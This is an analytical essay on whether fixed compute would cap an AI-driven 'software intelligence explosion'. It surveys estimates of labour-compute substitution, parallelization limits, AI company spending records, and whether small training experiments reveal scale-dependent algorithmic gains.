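Studies of factories compare larger and smaller workforces, but in an intelligence explosion the researchers would also become smarter and think faster. Research depends on intelligence more than most production does, so Davidson expects compute to limit smarter researchers less than it would limit a larger number of ordinary ones.

The evidence is a small survey reported in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median employee. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times faster before seeing the replies.

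This does not refute the manufacturing figure, although talent within the human range seems enough to break a ceiling of about 6. The ceiling is a multiple of today's pace, and AI companies already employ some of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that replacing a company's actual staff with one made up entirely of its best would speed research up by about 2.5 times. That fits under a ceiling of 6, but it leaves only slightly more than a factor of two for a larger workforce, faster thinking and judgement beyond any human's. Eight opinions from friends are also weak evidence for any figure.

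Better researchers can raise the ceiling only by learning more from the same compute. If one brilliant researcher is simply worth twenty ordinary ones, intelligence is just another way of increasing L, and the ceiling stays where it was. But if better researchers chose experiments so well that each was worth two of today's, the effect would be the same as doubling K. The survey gives some support for this, because it attributed a 3.25-fold difference between the best and the median staff to the choice of experiments.

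Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an older survey that bears more directly on the ceiling. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. They expected overall AI progress to be between 1.5 and 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the average to estimate the speedup in software progress alone, because about half of recent progress came from more training compute.

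So 900 times the labour would give roughly ten times the pace of software progress. With equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula gives that result when ρ is about −0.2 (σ of 0.83). This bottleneck is weaker than in manufacturing, but it still caps progress at around 32 times the original pace. The answers varied so widely that they rule out very little. An answer of 1.5 would imply a much stronger bottleneck, and one of 20 would imply almost none.

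### Experiments that get cheaper

Davidson also disputes that compute is the scarce input, because researchers need experiments and compute matters only for running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability on the same chips, so neither research labor nor the number of experiments would stay fixed.

A sceptic can answer that cheap tests of yesterday's models are of little use. What matters may be the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests that use a sizeable fraction of the compute in the largest training runs, say 1%. Whitfill and Wu define this number as

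E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. Better algorithms make research compute and training compute more productive by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A company could then run many more tests at last year's level of capability, but no more near the new frontier.

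In this version of the model, neither more efficient algorithms nor a high but constant value of x removes the bottleneck. A company with x = 1,000 starts with a thousand times as many useful experiments, but it still can't increase that number as its AI workforce grows. The bottleneck weakens only if x keeps rising, which would require AI researchers to get steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

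Davidson thinks they might, and he also argues that the sceptic's answer conflicts with the record of the past decade. Over that period, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world had enough compute to run fell sharply. If that number were the binding constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and by Davidson's account it didn't.

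This is a serious problem for the view that near-frontier experiments alone set the pace, but less so for the wider worry about fixed hardware. Training runs grew throughout that decade, and larger runs may have opened up new ways to improve algorithms even as companies could afford fewer of them. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out. Researchers may also have become better at extrapolating in those years, and that improvement may not continue indefinitely.

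Chan, Davidson and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is uncertain whether they do. Small tests can mislead researchers about what works at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

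### Other routes and implausible ceilings

In the constant-elasticity model with complements, the scarcest input limits the pace of research. Davidson suggests that AI progress might depend instead on whichever research approach works best. AI researchers could extrapolate from small tests, design far better experiments, build better software around existing models, or use a model's output to train its successor. If any one of these approaches could keep producing progress without much compute, the company would shift its effort there.

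The argument works only if the chosen route can still be improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some kinds of efficiency have low limits. If the low-level code that runs a model uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfect code can at most double the speed. AI researchers might quickly exhaust several such routes, producing a burst of progress before they had to return to work that needs large experiments. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may improve much further, so the argument depends on how many of these algorithms AI researchers can improve with little compute.

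Davidson also thinks most of the implied ceilings are too low. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He finds it implausible that a company with trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than 10 times, and he doubts any limit below about 30. He therefore rejects most of the economists' range and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

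Davidson bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of things that abundant labour would make possible, including optimising every part of the software, thinking much harder about each design, running smaller tests, and stopping failing experiments early. Most of these have no close parallel in manufacturing, where a washing-machine factory, for example, can't learn much from building miniature machines.

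Lists like this can easily produce estimates that are too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their estimates of separate gains from automated researchers and got a speedup of 417 times, which they rejected as too large. They settled on 25, which other methods supported. Similarly, the individual gains estimated by the five employees surveyed in 2024 multiplied to an average of about 14, compared with about 5 when they estimated the total directly. Individual savings probably overlap, or run into a shared limit that the list leaves out. Davidson himself says that a sceptic could reasonably accept and defend a low maximum speed.

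### Davidson's estimate of the odds

If ρ does lie between −0.2 and 0, Davidson thinks scarce compute probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. In the table, a hundred times today's labour raises the pace of research 6-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 10-fold at ρ = 0, a modest difference. With 100,000 times the labour, the pace rises 20-fold and 316-fold.

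This comparison is about the speed of research, which can be high without continuing to rise. Suppose full automation immediately multiplies research labour by 1,000. At ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, progress jumps to ten times its old pace. After that, 1% more labour adds only 0.2% to research effort, so r would have to exceed 5 for the pace to keep rising. Eth and Davidson's range for r, before they correct for fixed compute, is only 1 to 4. With r below 5, progress would peak soon after automation and then slow down, though it might stay well above today's pace for some time. Experiments that needed less compute or gave more information would relax this condition, so Davidson's conclusion needs his other replies as well as the range for ρ.

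He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines the event as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without extra hardware. If efficiency normally triples each year, that increase represents about ten and a half years of progress, so research would have to average more than ten times its normal pace that year. A ceiling of 6 would make that impossible, and a ceiling of 32 would allow it only if the growing difficulty of research didn't pull the average below the required pace.

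An acceleration could fall short of this definition and still be very large. A 1,000-fold gain in a year would be more than six years of normal progress. The estimate also means that, despite these replies, Davidson still thinks an explosion by his definition is less likely than not. He says he may not disagree much with Epoch AI about the outcome. They differ mainly over whether evidence from factories is strong or weak.

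Every ceiling in this section assumes a fixed stock of chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop that assumption and let AI improve several technologies at once, while rising output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough, so in that setting a shortage of compute slows an explosion but doesn't rule it out.

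### Limits on parallel work

Even a company with unlimited chips could have more researchers than it could use. Economists usually assume that doubling every input to production at least doubles output, because a firm can build a second factory just like the first. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that research is different because two teams that design the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks that teams can do at the same time, and then combine the results.

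The standard growth model allows for some duplication by setting λ below 1, but it puts no limit on parallel work. Trammell shows why unlimited parallel work is unrealistic with the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

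Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up research and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate their work on a single project. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the capacity to use them in parallel. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer input, which could explain why growth models have left out parallelization technology. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than the capacity to coordinate them.

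Two things keep AI research from being fully parallel:

- Experiments have serial depth, because a training run proceeds step by step. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.
- Researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next.

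Trying every possible model at once would not get around the limit on compute. A model with ten trillion parameters, even if each were a single bit, would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device large enough just to store them all.

What happens after automation depends on how quickly parallel capacity improves. The growth equation can illustrate this with r at 1.5 and λ at 1. Each tenfold gain in efficiency then supplies ten times as many AI researchers and makes research about 4.6 times harder. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which look like this once capacity is the scarcer input:

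- Capacity grows at least as fast as the number of researchers. All of them can work productively, and the explosion goes ahead as in the standard model. The growth rate of efficiency roughly doubles with each tenfold gain.
- Capacity grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the difficulty of research. An explosion still happens, only more gradually. If capacity rises sixfold for each tenfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate goes up by about 30% each time.
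- Capacity grows only as fast as the difficulty of research, here 4.6-fold. Progress may be much faster than before automation, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

If capacity improved even more slowly, progress would slow down. Past estimates that put r above 1 therefore don't show that research on fixed inputs will explode, although an r below 1 still means that it won't.

This limit differs from the compute ceiling because better technology can raise it without any new chips. An early version of Trammell's model in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* shows the difference. It uses the constant-elasticity formula with a negative ρ, but replaces K with the current quality of software. At any moment, extra researchers can speed up progress only so much, but the maximum speed rises as software improves. However, improving parallel capacity is itself a research problem,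 subject to the same limits.

AI systems may work in parallel better than human teams, because new copies can start with everything that existing copies know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large, one-off jump in parallel capacity when AI takes over from human researchers. But a growing population of AI researchers could eventually use up even a large increase in capacity. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. However, developers may learn to make AI systems more varied than any human team.

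The limit applies mainly to gains from adding researchers. Improving each researcher's judgement doesn't require a company to divide its work further, so AI research could still accelerate through better choices of what to try. Trammell argues only that parallel capacity is one of the quantities that determine whether and when an explosion occurs, and he notes that hardly anyone has measured it.

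To start doing so, he proposes an experiment in which researchers give AI agents a well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. They would repeat the task with increasingly large groups of agents, give each group the same amount of time, and record how much progress it made. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or spend their effort on coordination. The researchers could then improve the agents' tools for working together and see how far that point moved.

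Fixing the period is meant to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of research. METR's earlier test can't separate the two. Its agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, but they might have been getting in one another's way or running out of easy improvements. Because tests on a small model would finish quickly, the experiment would probably reveal more about coordination than about delays from large training runs.

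## Company records: can researchers replace experimental compute?

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ, largely determines how tightly a fixed stock of chips would cap research. The usual estimate of σ comes from factory data. Whitfill and Wu looked for a better one in the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got two estimates, one implying that researchers can replace compute quite easily and the other that they can't replace it at all.

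### Reading σ from prices

Outsiders can't observe how much a researcher or a chip contributes to progress, but they can see roughly how much of each a company uses and what it pays for them. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants its research at the lowest cost should respond by using more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more.

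Suppose that pay rises tenfold relative to the price of computation. At σ = 2, the company ends up with 100 times as much compute per researcher. At σ = 1 it has 10 times as much, and at σ = 0.5 about 3 times. At σ = 0 it keeps the old ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and has no use for more. As an equation:

log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(pay ÷ price of compute)

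The estimate of σ is the slope of the line that best fits the data. Each company can have its own constant, so a company that has always used a lot of compute per head doesn't distort the slope. The method assumes that companies choose their mix of researchers and compute sensibly. It also assumes that AI did none of the research before 2025, which Whitfill and Wu consider borderline for 2024.

The study used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 of them were for DeepMind. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices came from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. The study calculated training compute by adding up the compute used for all the models a company trained in a given year. It had no yearly figures for research compute, so it assumed one third of training compute for every company in every year.

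### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) using raw compute as the input. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

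The answers differ because computation became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs come to use a thousand times as much of it. A test at 1% of the size of the largest run then costs a hundred times as much as before.

In the data, compute's share of research spending grew over the decade while staff's share shrank. If companies were buying raw compute, they spent a larger share on an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when they can substitute it for other inputs. But if they were buying near-frontier experiments, the input was getting more expensive, and its growing share suggests that they couldn't easily replace it.

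The two estimates of σ have very different implications. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, multiplying labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed speeds up research about 330-fold at σ = 2.58. An explosion then requires only that r, the return to research, exceed 1. At σ = 0, the extra labour adds nothing. Research could then speed up only if AI researchers learned more from small tests or if the company moved chips from training to research, which would give a one-time gain.

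Neither number plausibly holds under all conditions. At σ = 2.58, a company with no research compute would still progress at about a third of its present pace. The employees surveyed in 2024, whose answers Kokotajlo and Lifland used, expected 900 times the labour to speed up software progress roughly tenfold, which is far from both extremes.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

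| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

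They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for near-frontier experiments, but less so for raw compute. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, and when σ is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling. At 0.89 that ceiling would be high: more than 300 times today's pace if compute and labour have equal weights, or about 30 times if compute has a weight of two thirds. From 2020 onwards, the period most like the present, the estimate is within one standard error of 1.

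The standard errors are probably also too small, because they are based on only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors of the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95% range for near-frontier experiments then reaches about 0.7, the manufacturing figure that the study was meant to improve on.

### The assumed one-third ratio

Some of the pay data are rough estimates. DeepMind's accounts give total spending on staff for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's give it for 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu inferred pay from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites, assuming that salary is 40% of total compensation. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. Errors in the pay data are probably not the main problem, though, because DeepMind has the best pay data and its data alone give similar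 results.

Research compute is a bigger worry. The one-third ratio comes from press reports on OpenAI's finances in 2024, which put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI, using the same reports, assumed the period was two years and counted $2 billion for 2024. Epoch AI also didn't know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combined the two into $5 billion of research and development. Final training runs took only about 10% of that total, and most of the rest went to experiments.

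By this estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on final training runs, rather than a third as much, a 27-fold difference. The kind of training the ratio refers to matters because the study's data on training come from models that companies made public.

An error of this size wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, because multiplying research compute by 27 throughout changes the equation's constant but not its slope. Permanent differences between companies don't matter either. The estimates are wrong if the ratio changed over time, and it very likely did. GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research and development compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That was after the study's period, but it shows how quickly the ratio can change.

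If research compute grew more slowly than training runs between 2014 and 2024, the estimate of 2.58 is too high. The other estimate would be affected more seriously. A fixed ratio means every company could run as many near-frontier experiments in 2024 as in 2014, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot. In Davidson's account of the decade, described above, the number of these experiments fell sharply. If companies kept making progress with fewer experiments as experiments became more expensive, there was more substitution than a σ of zero allows.

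The assumption also undermines the best argument for choosing between the two versions. The equation for near-frontier experiments includes training compute as an extra term. Whitfill and Wu argue that adding this term shouldn't change σ if raw compute is the right input, yet σ dropped from 2.58 to about zero. But research compute in their data is training compute divided by three, so the added term is part of the quantity the equation is meant to explain. Adding it could therefore change σ even if raw compute were the right input. The overlap also makes the equation's close fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation, much less impressive. With training compute on both sides, the estimate of σ depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices.

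The study is therefore weak evidence for either answer. Whitfill and Wu do not choose one, and a later paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and others calls the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli interprets the findings as ranging from perfect complements to substitutes, but varies σ only from 0 to 0.83 in the simulations described earlier. Uncertainty about σ accounts for just 2% of the uncertainty in those simulations. That is little reassurance, because the simulations leave out experimental compute, the input that may be scarce.

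### Newer records of how companies use compute

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai have since disclosed their spending on research and development compute, in filings for their January 2026 Hong Kong listings. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu calculated the shares for final training runs given earlier, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, by converting the computation behind each released model into chip-hours and multiplying by rental prices. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

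Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea. But about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share drops to about 12%, close to Z.ai's and not far above OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if followers clearly needed fewer experiments, that would not show that researchers can replace experiments, since followers would be relying on experiments other companies had already run.

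Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses totaled $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $2.9 billion includes staff costs, which Epoch could not separate out. Even if all of it went to staff, compute would make up 59% of combined spending on research compute and staff. This share helps set the weight of compute in the constant-elasticity formula. But a single year's split is compatible with any value of σ, so estimating σ requires data on how the split changes when prices change.

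AI labour is now changing the split in a way that the 2014–2024 data could not capture. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced that family of models, reports that the company's internal use of AI agents grew roughly 22-fold, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process), alongside the 100-fold growth in coding inference's share of research compute mentioned earlier. OpenAI doesn't give the starting share, but it can't have been above 1%, since a 100-fold increase would then have taken it past 100%. It might have risen from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%.

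This growth may not show that AI labour can replace experiments. It could look that way by the reasoning Whitfill and Wu applied to prices, since better models supply more research labour per chip-hour, making AI labour cheaper, and OpenAI has responded by giving it a larger share of its chips. But the earlier models couldn't do much of this work at any price, and the new AI labour may be replacing human programmers instead. It may even increase the demand for experiments, since faster coding produces more ideas to test. OpenAI cautions that these adoption figures do not measure research progress.

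Extending the study to 2026 would require counting AI systems as part of the research staff, but companies don't publish what they spend on running them. The companies are also much larger than they were in the original sample. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

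### A trial or a survey that could settle it

Better bookkeeping would fix some of these problems, but not all. Spending reflects what managers believe researchers and chips are worth, and managers can be wrong. Prices, budgets and the size of training runs also changed together, so their separate effects are hard to isolate. Most importantly, compute has become more abundant relative to staff, whereas an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would make it much scarcer relative to labour, a change no company has been through. The staff records also treat all researchers as equally good, so they don't show what much smarter ones could do with the same chips.

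Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies run a randomized trial, giving research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Random assignment would prevent price trends and managers' beliefs from distorting the result. Such a trial would be expensive with human teams, so they propose using cheaper AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

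The survey would be useful, but a doubling is too small a change to estimate σ precisely. With equal weights on the two inputs, and assuming that doubling both doubles the pace, twice the researchers would speed up progress by 38% at σ = 0.7, 41% at σ = 1 and 47% at σ = 2.58. Few managers could judge the difference between 38% and 47%. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 4, 10 and 35 times as fast, and those differences are much easier to detect. A company couldn't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run one AI agent on some problems and a hundred on others, with the same budget for experiments.

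A trial would also need to vary the size of the model that the improvements are for. Cunningham and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, and the two versions of the company study differ on this point. Some teams could work on improvements for a small model and others on improvements for one a hundred times larger, with the same range of compute budgets. If both groups made similar progress on the same budget, raw compute would be the better measure of what research needs. If the teams working on the larger model made much less progress, the number of near-frontier experiments would be the better measure.

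## Training experiments: do small tests find the improvements that matter?

The number of experiments a company can run on a fixed stock of chips depends on how large each experiment has to be. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model with 486 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one B200, a recent Nvidia chip. A company with 100,000 of these chips could run about 19 million such tests a year. If the company's largest training run occupies all the chips for 100 days, a test at 1% of that size would occupy them all for a day, so the company could run only 365 tests of that size a year.

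A thousand times as many researchers would have plenty of experiments to run if small tests reliably identified good ideas. But if ideas can be judged only in tests near frontier scale, as in the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis that put σ at about zero, most of the extra researchers would have nothing to do.

### How much past progress small tests reproduce

A study of several hundred language models estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by experiment.

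They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one component at a time and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. These were the gains from the newer or better option:

- Normalizing the signal before each layer instead of after it: 1.87-fold
- Adjusting the parameters with the AdamW method instead of plain gradient descent: 1.67-fold
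- Encoding word positions as rotations instead of adding sine waves: 1.44-fold
- A newer activation function, SwiGLU: 1.17-fold
- A different schedule for the learning rate: less than 5%

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation. Adding published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token) brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The historical estimate is 290 times larger.

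Scale can explain much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. Its advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at one loss and 29-fold at a lower one. On their fitted curves, the advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, reaching about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, even with an early Transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels.

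A better balance between model size and training text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the improvements that work equally well at any scale together contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the reconstructed total for 2023 to about 3,360-fold. That is nearly 12 doublings of efficiency, and more than 10 of them come from the Transformer and the better balance, two improvements whose benefits depend on scale.

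A small test would miss the second of these improvements. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that developers should increase model size and training text equally fast, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the second rule. Under this formula, the two rules do equally well at 10^19 operations, so a test at that scale would have shown no reason to switch. The gain is 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and almost 18-fold at 10^24.

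The exact totals are not very reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' own checks show that if the difference between the Transformer's slope and the LSTM's were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress across that range, so that finding is more reliable than the totals.

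Epoch AI also suspects that much of the historical gain came from better data, which these experiments did not test. But the study may understate the role of scale, because it treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites two other studies that put this gain at 7-fold for 10^22 operations and 20-fold for 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

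### Did the big advances need big tests?

In an article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms to scale-dependent advances, and thinks this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

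The article draws on a 2025 study he co-wrote, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues). The study estimates the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, using training costs from the 2017 paper that introduced it, and the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7- to 11-fold. The lower mixture-of-experts figure comes from comparing Google's Switch Transformer with an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation per token. The upper one comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. The study classes mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent because very large models make the best use of the extra parameters, but its own models were too small to test this.

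They did test several other changes, on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows the efficiency gain at each size. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster code for the attention step) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
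| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes noticeably hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one. That fits Josephson's argument, though neither change helped at either size. The gains in the first three rows shrank in the larger model, although Sanderson and colleagues class these changes as useful at any scale. Two model sizes, one about twice the other, aren't enough to establish a trend, and the team stopped training long before the models had finished improving.

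The Transformer is weaker evidence for Josephson than it looks, because its benefit can be seen without a huge run. The smaller of the two Transformers in the 2017 paper beat the best earlier system for translating English into German with less than a twentieth of the computation. Its training took 3.3 × 10^18 operations, which a single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for current hardware, would repeat in a little over two hours. The test was large for 2017 but would be trivial for an AI company now. The Transformer's benefit grows with scale, but it was already well ahead at the smallest scales compared in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

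If a company's stock of chips were fixed, its training runs would stop growing, and so would the gains from existing scale-dependent improvements. But if AI researchers found a new design whose benefit grew as steeply with scale, the company could apply it immediately at the scale it had already reached, where the benefit would be large. Recognizing such a design from tests small enough to run in large numbers would be harder.

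### Extrapolating from small runs

Davidson thinks researchers could find the improvements that matter by extrapolating from tests that use an ever smaller share of a company's compute. The experiments on scale by Gundlach and colleagues are some evidence for this. Their final tests took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. A single pair of small runs would have shown that the Transformer was better, but it took a series of runs at different sizes to show that its lead was growing. A company choosing between two designs needs to know which will perform better at full scale, and this is much easier to predict than the size of the difference.

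*ArchSpace* (2026) tested a prediction of this kind more directly by fitting a formula to short training runs and using it to predict the loss of billion-parameter models trained on about 13 times as much text per parameter. The predictions were off by about 1% on average, but loss changes slowly with compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the Transformer, a 1% error at a loss of 2.5 corresponds to an error of roughly 50% in compute, which is more than many real improvements save. However, the formula overestimated the loss every time, and a consistent bias would partly cancel out in a comparison between two methods.

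Extrapolating from small experiments has also failed badly. OpenAI based its 2020 advice on model size on such an extrapolation, and later researchers traced the mistake in that advice partly to the small size of the models. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Tillman cites a study that found the same pattern in data filtering. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

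Some ideas may give no useful signal in a small model. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, although someone could have had the idea then. A model has to solve some problems correctly before reinforcement learning has any successes to reward. Running far more small tests would not get around this.

### Did progress continue without large tests?

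Scale-dependent improvements also weaken Davidson's historical argument that progress did not slow down as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because measured progress can continue when research has stalled. Gundlach and colleagues consider a single mixture-of-experts design that developers train with more compute each year. The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer, which scales equally well in their model, doesn't grow at all.

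Tillman estimates how much efficiency gains depend on the scale of training runs, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs kept growing, doubling every 7 months. For a developer whose runs stayed at 10^18 operations, it rose about 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the one-time switch to the Transformer, so even the 13-month doubling time overstates the rate of steady progress at that scale.

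Josephson has a different answer to Davidson. The tests researchers could run shrank relative to frontier runs but grew in absolute size. Experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips count as small at a leading company, but they are huge by the standards of a few years ago and probably large enough to reveal many scale-dependent improvements. If that is right, research kept its pace partly because chips became more plentiful. If the hardware were fixed, mid-sized tests would stop growing.

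Some recent evidence counts against the sceptics. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. If AI researchers can keep improving data and practice tasks through small tests, the bottleneck is less severe. But nobody has measured well how the benefits of this work change with scale. Tillman expects the benefits of reinforcement learning for reasoning to depend on scale too, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

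Tillman also thinks scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of improvements available, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at a higher level. A company that started automated research with enough chips for a run of 10^32 operations might find many algorithms that are useless at 10^27. A shortage of chips would then delay an explosion without making it smaller. Tillman and Davidson returned to these questions in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* in November 2026. AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions, and the two discuss the case for making it public.

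### AI agents on a fixed budget

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. In October 2024, a new optimizer called Muon reduced the training time by 21%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that developers later adopted Muon for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Muon is the best single example of a small test finding an improvement that matters, but it doesn't show how many of the contest's other improvements would also work in models that large.

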